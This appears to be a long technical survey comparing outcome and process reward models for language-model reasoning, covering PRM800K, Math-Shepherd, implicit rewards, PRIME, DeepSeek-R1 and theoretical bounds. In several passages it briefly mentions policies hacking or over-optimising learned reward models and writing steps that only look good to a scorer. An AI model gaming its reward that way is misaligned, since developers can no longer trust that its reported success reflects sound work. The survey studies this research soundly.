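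Later researchers have not settled on one rule. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) used the product for PRMs that output probabilities and the minimum for those that output unrestricted numbers, whose product would be meaningless. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) compared the product with the score of the last step alone, and the averages for the policies tested differed by at most one percentage point. For problems with images, *Grounding the Score* (2026) took the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of n step scores. This removes the penalty for length but is still sensitive to a very low score. It gives the first two solutions in the table 0.87 and 0.90.

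### Results on MATH and on new exams

With 1,860 solutions per problem to choose from, the PRM picked a correct one for 78.2 per cent of the 500 test problems, the ORM for 72.4 per cent, and majority voting for 69.6 per cent. The PRM was ahead of the ORM for every number of solutions per problem tested, and the gap widened as that number grew. Weighting the votes by the PRM's scores did not noticeably improve the results.

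A larger n gives a scorer more correct solutions to choose from, but also more wrong ones that look convincing. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the ORM got slightly worse as n increased, which is the overoptimisation that Cobbe and colleagues had seen on school arithmetic. The PRM's performance on the same solutions did not decline, even at n = 1,860, which is a KL divergence of about 6.5 nats by the standard formula. Extra solutions helped most on the hardest fifth, because correct ones were rare. The policy solved one trigonometry problem in only about one of every thousand attempts, and the PRM still found a correct solution. The PRM also missed some errors, such as a claim that a sequence repeats every 12 terms when it repeats every 10.

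These scores come from 2023 models. In *Hidden States as Early Signals* (2026), an open model with only 4 billion parameters reached 86.7 per cent by majority voting on the 2025 AIME, a harder competition. The difference between the scorers is now of more interest than the scores themselves.

Solutions to MATH problems circulate online, so some of them may have been in GPT-4's training data. The team therefore also tested the scorers on exams published after that data was compiled, with 100 solutions per question. These included AP exams, which test American high-school students on university-level material, and the AMC, a mathematics competition.

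| Exam | Questions | ORM, % | PRM, % | Majority voting, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 68.9 | 86.7 | 80.0 |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 68.9 | 80.0 | 71.7 |
| AP Physics | 45 | 77.8 | 86.7 | 82.2 |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 49.1 | 53.2 | 32.8 |
| All | 234 | 63.8 | 72.9 | 61.3 |

The PRM scored highest on every exam, including two outside mathematics. The ORM did worse than majority voting on all three AP exams and beat it overall only because of the AMC. Each exam is small, and the PRM's lead over the ORM on the AMC is only three or four questions, but because the PRM came first on every exam, memorised MATH solutions are unlikely to explain the main result.

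### The same solutions with different labels

The PRM and ORM compared on MATH were trained on different data. The PRM learned from PRM800K, which consists mostly of convincing wrong solutions. The ORM learned from 100 randomly drawn solutions per problem, a set more than ten times as large that shared no solutions with PRM800K. The team wanted the strongest reward model of each kind, and PRM800K alone would have given the ORM few correct solutions. Training the ORM on PRM800K plus random solutions did not improve it. The ORM's labels were also based only on the final answer, so solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning were labeled correct. The 5.8-point gap could therefore have come from the selection of solutions, these misleading labels, or the step labels.

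Separating these causes with human labellers would have been too expensive. The team instead used the finished PRM as the labeller for much smaller models, which had taken about 200 times less computation to pretrain. This resembles the gold reward model of Gao and colleagues, except that the final test still used the true answers. A small policy wrote between 1 and 200 solutions per problem, and the team trained three series of small reward models on identical solutions with different labels:

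| Example solution | Step labels from the large PRM | Single label from the large PRM | Single label from the answer check |
|---|---|---|---|
| All steps right | right at every step | right | right |
| Error in step 3, wrong answer | right, right, wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Error in step 3, right answer | right, right, wrong | wrong | right |

The large PRM's single label for a solution was "right" only if the PRM accepted every step. Comparing the two kinds of single label shows the harm done by correct answers reached through wrong reasoning. Comparing the large PRM's single label with its step labels shows how much it helps, on its own, to know where the error is.

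Both factors mattered. In best-of-500, the reward models trained on step labels did best at every amount of data, and those trained on the large PRM's single labels clearly beat those trained on the answer check. The paper says that knowing where the error is helps because it makes credit assignment easier. On a hard problem most solutions are wrong, so the label "wrong" carries little information. If 95 per cent of solutions fail, it carries 0.07 bits, while identifying which of ten equally likely steps contains the first error adds 3.3 bits. Lightman thought that much more outcome data might close this part of the gap.

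This is stronger evidence for step labels than the headline result, but the small PRMs were trained on labels from another PRM, which may be more regular and easier to learn than human labels. The experiment may also explain the near-tie on school arithmetic. Here too, the two methods performed about equally with few step labels and many outcome labels, and the advantage of step labels appeared as their number grew.

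The team used the same arrangement to estimate how much labelling active learning had saved. A small PRM ranked 1,000 solutions per problem. Of those chosen for labelling, 80 per cent were the wrong solutions it ranked highest, and the rest were the highest-ranked of the remaining solutions. Judging by the slopes of the fitted lines, a single round of this selection was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing at random. When the team retrained the selecting model between rounds, as they had done for PRM800K, training became unstable and the results were no better. The saving for PRM800K itself is therefore unknown.

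### A "negative alignment tax"

An alignment tax is the performance that developers give up when they choose a safer method. *Let's Verify Step by Step* concluded that process supervision has a negative alignment tax, because it is safer and performs better than outcome supervision. OpenAI's announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), added the qualification "at least in the math domain".

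The experiments support the claim about performance for these models and problems. The claim about safety was not tested and rests on Stuhlmüller and Byun's earlier argument for supervising process. A reader on the forum LessWrong pointed out, under *improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, that the experiments concern capabilities and connect to safety only by analogy. Unlike Uesato and colleagues, the team did not measure trace error in the chosen solutions, so the results do not show how often the PRM's correct answers came with sound reasoning.

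The announcement also stated that process supervision "directly trains the model" to reason in ways people endorse. The experiment, however, used the labels to train only the reward model. Best-of-n can discard bad reasoning, but it doesn't update the policy, so the policy can't learn from it to reason better or to write steps that merely look good to the PRM. The paper left to future work whether the benefits persist when a policy is trained against step scores.

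The accuracy figures also don't reflect the cost of process supervision. Checking a solution's final answer costs almost nothing, but a million human step labels were so expensive that, according to Lightman, the team had only one attempt at the full-scale project. He expected suitable labellers to become scarcer as the mathematics got harder, since people can't judge solutions to olympiad problems unless they can follow them.

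### Training on easy problems, scoring hard ones

One way around this shortage is to collect human labels only where people can judge reliably, and hope that the scorer also works on harder problems. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested this by training policies and scorers on levels 1 to 3 of MATH and using them on levels 4 and 5. The models were 7- and 34-billion-parameter versions of Llemma, an open mathematical model. The PRM learned from the easy part of PRM800K, the ORM from final answers, and a mixed scorer from both. The table gives the accuracy of the 34-billion-parameter models with 1,024 solutions per problem, using best-of-n or score-weighted voting.

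| Method of choice | Levels 1–3, % | Levels 4–5, % |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 68.5 | 26.4 |
| Best-of-n, PRM | 64.6 | 23.7 |
| Best-of-n, ORM | 65.0 | 23.7 |
| Best-of-n, mixed scorer | 67.4 | 27.0 |
| Weighted voting, PRM | 70.5 | 29.4 |
| Weighted voting, ORM | 71.5 | 30.2 |
| Weighted voting, mixed scorer | 74.4 | 32.6 |

Scorers that had never trained on a hard problem still improved voting on hard problems. The mixed scorer raised accuracy by about six percentage points on both the hard and the easy levels, which is a relative gain of 23 per cent on the hard levels and 9 per cent on the easy ones. Sun and colleagues' conclusion that scorers help more on hard problems is therefore true in relative terms.

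The PRM had no overall advantage over the ORM, and best-of-n with either did worse than choosing the most common answer. Both results differ from OpenAI's. Sun and colleagues suggested that their weaker base models made less reliable scorers, and that best-of-n over-optimised against their scores. With the 7-billion-parameter PRM, accuracy on easy problems did fall slightly beyond 256 solutions. Voting is less vulnerable to over-optimisation because one overrated solution cannot decide the answer alone. *SCAN* (2025) also got better results from weighted voting than from taking the top-scoring solution. The PRM may also have been at a disadvantage because its step labels were for GPT-4's solutions, while the ORM was trained on solutions from the researchers' own models.

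Reward models can learn to score solutions to harder problems without step labels. The ORM did so here, and in a separate programming test, an ORM trained only on introductory tasks helped select better programs for harder ones. Sun and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against the easy-problem PRM. This raised its accuracy on hard problems from 12.2 to 14.9 per cent, compared with 14.1 per cent for training on final answers to easy problems.

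The step from easy to hard was modest in this experiment. With only one answer per problem, the 34-billion-parameter policy reached 24.8 per cent accuracy over all levels after training on PRM800K solutions to easy problems, and 25.6 per cent after training on solutions to problems of every level. The researchers knew that the scorers worked at levels 4 and 5 because people can still check solutions there. The method would have to work without that confirmation on problems that nobody can check.

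## Step labels made without human annotators

OpenAI's human step labels were expensive and covered only one model's solutions. A developer whose policy was different, or changed during training, would need new labels. Researchers therefore looked for ways to derive step labels from cheap checks of final answers.

### Finishing the solution eight times

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the annotator with a second language model, the completer, and judged each step by where it led:

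1. Two policies, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, each wrote 15 solutions to every training problem in GSM8K and MATH. About 440,000 solutions remained after the removal of duplicates.
2. For each step, the completer received the problem and the solution up to that step, and finished the solution eight times.
3. An answer check compared the eight final answers with the stored one.
4. The number of correct endings determined the step's label.
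5. A PRM learned to predict the labels. Its lowest step score served as the score for the whole solution.

The results are called Monte Carlo step labels, after the technique of estimating a probability by random sampling. The soft label is the share of completions that end correctly, and the hard label is 1 if at least one does. If three of the eight completions from a step reach the stored answer, the soft label is 3/8 = 0.375 and the hard label is 1. If none does, both labels are 0.

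To test the labels, Wang and colleagues marked 160 GSM8K steps by hand. Hard labels based on four completions by a 70-billion-parameter model agreed with the human marks 86 per cent of the time. Older automatic methods, which compared each step with the steps of reference solutions, agreed 61 to 76 per cent of the time. More completions made the hard labels worse, because a faulty step then has more chances to lead to the right answer. If 5 per cent of completions from a faulty step reach the right answer, the step gets a hard label of 1 with probability 1 − 0.95^N, which is 19 per cent for four completions, 34 per cent for eight and 96 per cent for 64. Soft labels kept improving with more completions, but PRMs trained on the two kinds performed about equally. The labels were much worse when the completer had not trained on the problems being labelled, so the method is less suited to labelling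 new problems.

The table gives the accuracy of best-of-256 with a PRM trained on hard labels and an ORM trained on the same solutions.

| Policy | Test | Majority voting, % | ORM, % | PRM, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 70B | GSM8K | 88.0 | 91.8 | 93.2 |
| Llama 2, 70B | MATH-500 | 39.4 | 40.4 | 44.5 |
| Llemma, 34B | GSM8K | 82.6 | 90.0 | 90.9 |
| Llemma, 34B | MATH-500 | 44.2 | 43.7 | 46.0 |
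| DeepSeek, 67B | GSM8K | 88.2 | 92.6 | 93.3 |
| DeepSeek, 67B | MATH-500 | 45.4 | 45.3 | 47.0 |

On MATH, the PRM also did better than one trained on OpenAI's human labels. This doesn't show that the automatic labels were more accurate, because there were four times as many of them, and they were for solutions by open models like the ones in the test, whereas the human labels were for solutions by GPT-4.

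The PRM also helped in reinforcement learning. With a reward after every step, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model improved from 28.6 to 33.0 per cent on MATH, compared with 31.3 per cent when an ORM supplied the reward. Before this training, using the PRM to choose among the policy's solutions was more accurate than majority voting on MATH-500 (37.3 against 35.1 per cent), but afterwards it was less accurate (41.1 against 42.3 per cent).

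### A chance of success

A soft label is an estimate of

q_t = P(the final answer is correct | the problem and steps 1 to t),

which *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) adopts as the definition of a step's quality. With eight completions the estimate is rough. If the true value is 0.375, its standard error is 0.17.

Even a perfect estimate of q_t would not show whether step t is correct. In the solution about Sam's bread, a completer that continues from the faulty second step might correct the error or make the second mistake that cancels it. If one of eight completions reaches the right answer in either way, the faulty step gets a hard label of 1. The opposite error happens on difficult problems. Suppose a first step is correct, but the completer reaches the right answer from it only once in 50 attempts. There is then an 85 per cent chance that all eight completions fail and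 the correct step gets a label of 0.

A stronger completer is less likely to fail after a correct step, but more likely to repair a wrong step and so cause it to be labelled correct. *Athena* (2025) reports a trial with a completer distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length and check its own work. The completer repaired earlier mistakes so often that more than 98 per cent of steps were labelled correct. Such labels contain almost no information about the steps. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* tries to correct for these repairs.

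Hard labels also don't show how many completions were correct. According to *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026), positive labels based on few correct completions are the noisiest. If all values of q_t are equally likely beforehand, the estimate of q_t is about 0.2 after one correct completion out of eight and about 0.9 after eight out of eight, but both steps are labeled 1.

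In reinforcement learning, a model that predicts q_t is called a value model. It is well suited to search, where the task is deciding which unfinished solution to continue. In 2025, a team at Alibaba tested whether value models can also find mistakes.

### Monte Carlo, model and human labels compared

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), Zhang, Zheng and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team first trained a PRM on Monte Carlo labels for solutions to about 500,000 problems. It did no better than majority voting at choosing among eight answers, and it was worse at locating errors than a PRM trained on OpenAI's much smaller human-labeled dataset.

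They then compared three sources of labels, using PRMs with 7 billion parameters. For the model-judged labels, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model checked each solution step by step up to the first error. They tested the PRMs on best-of-8, averaged over seven benchmarks, and on *ProcessBench* (2024), a set of 3,400 solutions in which people have marked the first faulty step, if there is one. On *ProcessBench*, a scorer has to identify that step or judge the solution error-free. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on faulty solutions and on error-free ones, so a scorer that passes everything gets zero.

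| Source of step labels | Training samples | Best-of-8, % | ProcessBench, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, Math-Shepherd's data | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Monte Carlo, Qwen's data | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Model-judged, Qwen's data | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The four PRMs scored within 1.6 points of each other on best-of-8, and majority voting beat them all with 66.2 per cent. On ProcessBench their scores spanned almost 28 points, and the PRM trained on human labels came first, although its dataset was the smallest. Those labels covered only MATH problems, but the PRM also had a large advantage on olympiad problems. On Omni-MATH, the hardest subset, it located the error in 30 per cent of faulty solutions and passed 86 per cent of sound ones, compared with 12 and 54 per cent for the PRM trained with Monte Carlo labels on Qwen's data. The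 Monte Carlo PRM did better than the human-label PRM only on GSM8K.

ProcessBench tests whether a PRM can find the first error in a solution. The PRM800K annotators marked the same thing, so the benchmark somewhat favours human labels, but PRMs are meant to locate errors anyway. The model-judged and Monte Carlo labels on Qwen's data were for the same solutions, so the 6-point gap between them comes from the labelling method.

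### Right answers that hide wrong steps

Best-of-n evaluation scores only the final answer. Among the ProcessBench solutions with a correct answer, human annotators found a faulty step in 3.5 per cent on GSM8K, 18.8 per cent on MATH, 32.2 per cent on OlympiadBench and 51.8 per cent on Omni-MATH. A PRM that correctly rejects such a solution may therefore score lower on best-of-n than one that misses the error. Zhang and colleagues tested how often PRMs detected the errors in these solutions. On average across the four subsets, the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data detected 3.8 per cent and the one trained on human labels detected 38.2 per cent.

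Zhang and colleagues also found that several PRMs had shifted towards scoring outcomes. In four released models, including the one from Math-Shepherd, the final step, which usually states the answer, had the lowest score in more than 40 per cent of solutions. Since the minimum and the product of the step scores both depend heavily on the lowest score, these PRMs were to a large extent choosing solutions by their answers, as an ORM does. Zhang and colleagues attributed this shift to tuning PRMs for best-of-n. Monte Carlo labelling may also contribute, because there is nothing left to complete after the final step, so its label is just the result of the answer check.

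Monte Carlo scores also raise a problem for the aggregation rules used with human labels. Suppose a PRM gives the three steps of a solution 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0. If these are chances of eventual success, the last score already takes the earlier steps into account, and multiplying the scores to get 0.4 counts the early uncertainty again. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommended using the last score for PRMs of this kind and reported that it worked better. In their detailed results, however, the last score did slightly worse than the product for the Math-Shepherd PRM and two others built by the same method when a 7-billion-parameter policy wrote the solutions.

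To reduce label noise, they used a consensus filter, which keeps a solution only if the Monte Carlo labels and the judging model place the first error at the same step. The filter kept about 40 per cent of the 860,000 samples, and a PRM trained on these performed as well as the one trained on all the model-judged labels. Hard and soft labels had performed alike on unfiltered data because noise hid the difference, but hard labels were clearly better after filtering.

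The finished 7-billion-parameter PRM scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and 67.6 per cent on best-of-8, beating both majority voting and the PRM trained on human labels. It probably also learned from more data, since the team's larger filtered set held 1.5 million samples. Even so, labels made without annotators can train a better error-finder than the 2023 human labels, provided that a model reads the steps. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), the Qwen PRM still outperformed the paper's own method on ProcessBench, and a PRM trained on pseudo-labels scored far lower.

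*Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) labels a step by measuring how much it raises a model's probability for the right answer relative to a plausible wrong one. This takes over 80 per cent less computation than Monte Carlo labelling because the completer doesn't have to generate any text. The survey by Zheng and colleagues lists many other variants, including labelling by an ensemble of prompts. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* describes an attempt to do without labelled steps altogether.

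### Step scores from outcome labels alone

With ten steps and eight completions per step, Monte Carlo labelling requires 80 extra completions for every solution. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, avoided them by changing the form of an ORM. Instead of adding a layer that outputs a number, they used two language models, a fixed reference π_ref and a trained model π. The score of a solution y is

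r(y) = β log[π(y) / π_ref(y)],

where β is a constant, 0.05 in their experiments. Training uses only outcome labels. One version applies the usual cross-entropy loss with p = σ(r(y)), which makes correct solutions more likely under π and incorrect ones less likely.

A language model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for the tokens. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so every token has its own share of the score:

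r_t = β log[π(y_t | earlier tokens) / π_ref(y_t | earlier tokens)].

A token that is twice as likely under π as under π_ref has a reward of 0.05 × ln 2 ≈ 0.035. The sum of the token rewards in a step is the step's score, called an implicit process reward.

The split has a meaning beyond bookkeeping. Let q_t now stand for the sum of the token scores up to token t. Then

q_t = β log E[exp(r(y)/β)],

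where E averages over all the ways in which the reference model could finish the solution. To see this, note that exp(r(y)/β) equals π(y)/π_ref(y). In the average, the reference model's probabilities for the remaining tokens cancel, and those of π add up to one. The ratio for the first t tokens is all that remains, and β times its logarithm is q_t.

The partial score is therefore a kind of average of the final scores that are still possible. It lies between their mean, which corresponds to a soft label, and their maximum, which corresponds to a hard label. If two equally likely endings would score 1 and 0, q_t is 0.62 for β = 1 and 0.97 for β = 0.05. Yuan and colleagues argued that lying between the two should make the scores more accurate than either kind of Monte Carlo label. The identity gives limited support for this claim, because it holds for any pair of language models, even an untrained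 pair. It guarantees that the step scores are consistent with the model's own outcome scores, but those may be wrong. With β = 0.05, a single overrated ending can also dominate the average.

In best-of-n tests on MATH-500 with three policies, the strongest version averaged 50.4 per cent. The team's reimplementation of Math-Shepherd, trained on the same problems and solutions, averaged 47.8 per cent. The cross-entropy version averaged 48.4 per cent and needed about 39 times less computation for data and training than Math-Shepherd. Further training on Monte Carlo step labels brought no gain, though Yuan and colleagues warned that those labels were noisy. The starting model, a chat model with no reward training on their data, reached 45.8 per cent with each solution's likelihood as its score.

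Implicit PRMs have done poorly in later tests of error-finding. On ProcessBench, Zhang and colleagues measured an F1 of about 31 for two implicit PRMs, and *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) measured 24 or 25 for another, depending on how the step score is calculated. *LaSeR* (2025) identified a bias towards length. In all 32 solutions to one competition problem, the running total rose with the number of tokens, even though wrong solutions tend to be longer. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis in which implicit token rewards fit the training data well but often generalise poorly.

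### PRIME

Implicit rewards are practical because retraining the PRM requires only outcome labels, and reinforcement learning on problems with stored answers produces new labels at every step. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses this in a training method called PRIME. The policy, the PRM and the reference all start as copies of one model. In each round, the policy writes four solutions to each of 256 problems, and an answer check marks them. The PRM scores every token and trains on the new marks. At each token, the policy then trains on the sum of the solution's mark and the PRM's scores from that token onwards, each measured relative to the other solutions to the same problem.

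Cui and colleagues started from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that averaged 28.8 per cent on seven tests of mathematics and programming. After 240 rounds of training, the average was 36.9 per cent with outcome rewards alone and 41.0 per cent with PRIME. PRIME took 40 per cent as many rounds to reach the same training reward, but each round took 28 per cent longer, so it was about twice as fast overall. With three other reinforcement learning algorithms, PRIME's advantage was 1.7 to 3.6 points.

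The comparison of fixed and updated PRMs is relevant to overoptimisation. One PRM was pretrained on 500,000 additional solutions. When the researchers froze it, it distinguished right solutions from wrong ones well at first, but became steadily less accurate as the policy changed. PRMs that kept training became more accurate. A PRM that began as a copy of the policy's own model, with no reward training, led to a better policy than the pretrained PRM, whether or not the pretrained PRM was frozen. Cui and colleagues suggested that a PRM is less affected by unfamiliar data when it starts from the policy's own model and trains only on the policy's solutions.

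PRIME still relies on an answer check for the labels and for half of the policy's signal, so it cannot be used unmodified where no check exists. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) extends the idea to agents by training the implicit PRM on pairs of attempts, one better than the other, so outcomes need not be simply right or wrong.

### Rewarding progress

A Monte Carlo score describes the whole solution so far, and says little about what the latest step added. Suppose one solution falls from a 0.9 chance of success to 0.6 after a bad step, while another climbs from 0.2 to 0.5 after a good one. Scored by q_t, the bad step wins. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, proposed to reward the change instead:

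progress of step t = q_t − q_(t−1).

The bad step now earns −0.3 and the good one +0.3, and a step that only restates the problem earns about zero.

They also argued that the chances should come from a "prover", a separate policy that finishes the solutions, rather than from the policy being trained. A prover that solves everything recovers from any mistake, as the completer in *Athena* did, and one that solves nothing fails after any step, so in both cases q_t never changes and all steps earn zero. In test-time search, scorers trained to predict progress were over 8 per cent more accurate than ORMs and 1.5 to 5 times as compute-efficient.

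The changes over a solution add up to the final outcome minus the chance of success at the start. So for a given problem, progress rewards change when the policy gets credit but not how much it gets in total. Cui and colleagues made a similar point about PRIME, whose token scores are also differences between successive values. They linked it to a 1999 result that rewards of this form can speed up learning without changing which policy is best. Such rewards suit credit assignment, but they don't help catch hidden errors. In Sam's solution, the second mistake turns a probable failure into a correct answer, so it would earn a large positive reward.

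### Scorers that write a critique

All the PRMs described so far output a number directly. *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025) calls them discriminative, in contrast to generative PRMs, which assess a step by writing text. A generative PRM's score is typically the probability it assigns to a word such as "correct" or "yes". Such a model can redo a calculation before judging the step, and it can use more computation on a difficult solution by writing more.

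*Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) introduced ThinkPRM, made by taking models that already reason at length and fine-tuning them on 1,000 synthetic examples of step-by-step checking. These examples contained only 8,000 step labels, about a hundredth of the number used for the discriminative PRMs in the comparison. ThinkPRM beat those PRMs by up to 8 points of F1 on ProcessBench, and checking for longer improved its results further. Presumably so few examples are enough because the underlying model can already check mathematics. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini reached an F1 of 87.9 with prompting alone, higher than every PRM they tried. The drawback is the time it takes to write a critique of every candidate solution.

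### How much of the distinction is left

In 2023, "outcome data" and "process data" meant two kinds of label, and each produced its own kind of scorer. Now outcome labels can train a model that scores every token, and a model with a score for every step may in practice be judging the answer. Researchers also use ordinary ORMs as step scorers. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) did so by comparing the score before and after each step. Zhang and colleagues did it by scoring ever longer parts of a solution, with these results on ProcessBench:

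| Scorer | Basis of its step scores | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit PRM (EurusPRM, first stage), 7B | Outcome labels | 31.2 |
| Math-Shepherd PRM, 7B | Outcomes of completions | 31.5 |
| Qwen ORM, 72B | One score per solution | 38.9 |
| PRM with human labels, 7B | People's reading of the steps | 56.5 |
| Qwen PRM, 7B | Completions and a model's reading of the steps | 73.5 |
| o1-mini | Its own reading of the steps | 87.9 |

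The models differ in size and training data, so small differences in their results mean little. But the 72-billion-parameter ORM located errors better than two models presented as process scorers. The large gap in the table is between scorers whose step scores derive from how solutions end and those for which a person or a model read the steps, and it is unrelated to the format of the score.

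## Comparisons of outcome and process scoring since 2025

In January 2025, while other groups were still improving step labels, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason using checks on its final answers, without a PRM. The company's report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), lists PRMs among its unsuccessful attempts.

### Why DeepSeek dropped step scores

DeepSeek began with R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. For each question, the policy wrote 16 solutions. One rule compared the final answer with the stored one, or ran the program against test cases, and another rewarded the required format. The training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), then compared the rewards within the group. A solution with reward r_i received the advantage

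A_i = (r_i − group mean) / (group standard deviation),

which applied equally to all its tokens. If 4 of the 16 solutions are right and all have the correct format, each right one gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. During training, accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

DeepSeek gave three reasons for dropping PRMs:

- It is hard to define a step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Labels from models may be poor, and human labelling does not scale.
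- A learned PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes more computation and complicates the whole process.

Only the first two are specific to steps. DeepSeek also worried about hacking with learned ORMs, and used neither kind of reward model on reasoning tasks. It accepted the risk for general requests, which have no answer check. It trained a helpfulness model on 66,000 preference pairs and a safety model on 106,000 labelled answers. It used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 training steps in R1's final stage, because longer use could lead to hacking.

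The decision was influential because R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on reasoning tasks, and because DeepSeek published the model and an account of its training. According to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, the company also submitted the work to peer review at *Nature*, which is rare for an AI developer. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) describes the PRM decision and the reasons for it, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents it as a question and answer. The guide adds reasons that were not among DeepSeek's three, such as the conjecture that step rewards would have kept the policy from learning to correct itself. This resembles DeepSeek's own hypothesis that human-defined reasoning patterns limit what a policy can discover.

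DeepSeek wrote that its failures do not mean PRMs cannot produce good reasoning models. The attempts date from early in the project, before PRIME showed how to keep a PRM up to date using only outcome labels. R1's success shows that answer checks were enough for a strong base model on checkable problems, but not that step scores would have added nothing. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed the *Nature* paper, told Science News that if the right answer is already among the base model's 15 most probable ones, training can move it to the top. Outcome rewards provide much less training signal when the policy never finds the right answer.

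### When totals are enough to learn from

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie), which appeared a month after R1, gave a theoretical reason to expect outcome data to suffice. Its method takes a fixed set of solutions, each with one total reward, estimates step rewards that add up to the right totals, and trains a policy on those estimates. The risk is that errors in the estimates cancel within a solution. If the estimate is one point too high for step 2 and one point too low for step 7, the total is still right, but a policy that takes step 2 without step 7 gets a reward that is one point too high.

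The theorem limits this danger by assuming good state-action coverage. A state is the situation before a step, and an action is the step taken there. Coverage is measured by

C is the largest value, over all states s and actions a, of P(new policy reaches s and takes a) / P(data policy reaches s and takes a).

A small C means that the data include plenty of examples of every single step the new policy takes, though perhaps not in the same combination. The error in the estimated value of the new policy is then at most of the order of

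H^(3/2) × √(C log(|R|/δ) / n),

where H is the number of steps, n the number of solutions in the data, |R| the number of reward functions under consideration and δ the accepted probability that the bound fails. Cancelling errors come to light because many routes pass through the same state. If the estimate overrates some routes into a state but not others, the same endings follow both, and no error in the endings can cancel both.

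For example, a maze might have ten junctions in a row, with two paths from each to the next. If the data come from someone who chooses at random and the new policy always turns left, the policy turns left twice as often as the data do at each junction, so C is 2. But the complete route is 2^10 = 1,024 times as likely under the policy as in the data, so a guarantee based on coverage of complete routes would need about 500 times as much data as one based on C.

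Text has no such junctions, because a language model writes token by token and its state is all the text so far, so two different texts never lead to the same state. The last state contains the whole solution, so C becomes the ratio for complete solutions. This ratio can grow exponentially with length, as Jia, Rakhlin and Xie acknowledge in their analysis of training on preference pairs, and the bound is then too loose to be useful. The theorem therefore does little to weaken the credit assignment argument for language models. This doesn't prove that step labels are better, since the usual guarantees for learning from steps depend on the same coverage. The theorem also covers only fixed data, whereas R1 wrote new solutions throughout its training. It treats factors such as H^(3/2) as unimportant, although by its bound, solutions with ten times as many steps could require a thousand times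 as much data.

A more practical result in the paper is that rewarding each step with the chance of success, which Monte Carlo step labels estimate, can produce a policy that falls short of the best by a third of the maximum reward. The progress rewards of Setlur and colleagues leave the best policy unchanged. Suppose two solutions start with a 0.5 chance of success. After each of three steps, the chances are 0.9, 0.9 and 0 for the wrong solution, and 0.3, 0.4 and 1 for the right one. Adding up the chances gives the wrong solution 1.8 and the right one 1.7. Progress rewards add up the changes in those chances instead, which gives the wrong solution −0.5 and the right one +0.5.

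### Four kinds of scorer in 14 domains

Most of the evidence for PRMs came from mathematics. In October 2025, *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* compared discriminative and generative versions of both the ORM and the PRM, all built on the same base models. The generative ORM writes a critique of the whole solution, ending in "yes" or "no", and the researchers averaged its probability of "yes" over several critiques. The generative PRM writes a verdict on each step, stops at the first one it marks as wrong, and then gives its "yes" or "no".

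The researchers first used mathematical tests and PRM800K, which has human labels. They then used MMLU-Pro, which has ten-option multiple-choice questions in 14 domains, including law and health. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the solutions, and a 70-billion-parameter one labelled the steps. The table shows how the scorers ranked in best-of-n.

| Scorer | Mathematics, human step labels | 14 domains, step labels from a model |
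|---|---|---|
| Generative ORM | Slightly ahead of the generative PRM | Best overall |
| Generative PRM | Ahead of both discriminative scorers | Not competitive |
| Discriminative PRM | Ahead of the discriminative ORM | Level with the discriminative ORM |
| Discriminative ORM | Last | Level with the discriminative PRM |

The pattern across the 14 domains also held with smaller scorers, and for solutions by four other policies with 3 to 70 billion parameters.

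The researchers' main explanation is length. A PRM has many chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly rejects 2 per cent of sound steps, independently of one another, it will find a false error in 18 per cent of sound ten-step solutions and in 64 per cent of sound 50-step ones. The paper's theorem makes a similar point about the product of step scores. The errors add up in the logarithm of the product, and over T steps the mean squared error of that logarithm is at least

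(σ² − 2γ)T,

where σ² is the minimum variance of the error at each step and γ limits how far errors at different steps offset one another. With σ = 0.1 and γ = 0, a typical score is off by a factor of at least 1.4 after ten steps and 2.7 after 100.

For ORMs, the paper derives a bound that does not depend on length, but it assumes that the noise in an ORM's score doesn't grow with length, which is close to assuming the conclusion. In addition, the theorem is about the product of the step scores, whereas the experiments used the minimum for the discriminative PRM.

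The measurements partly support this. PRMs got worse relative to ORMs at telling right solutions from wrong ones as the solutions got longer. Across the 14 domains, the correlation between average solution length and improvement over majority voting was −0.61 for the generative PRM, −0.06 for the discriminative PRM, and 0.32 and 0.40 for the two ORMs. With so few domains, only the first correlation is clearly distinguishable from chance.

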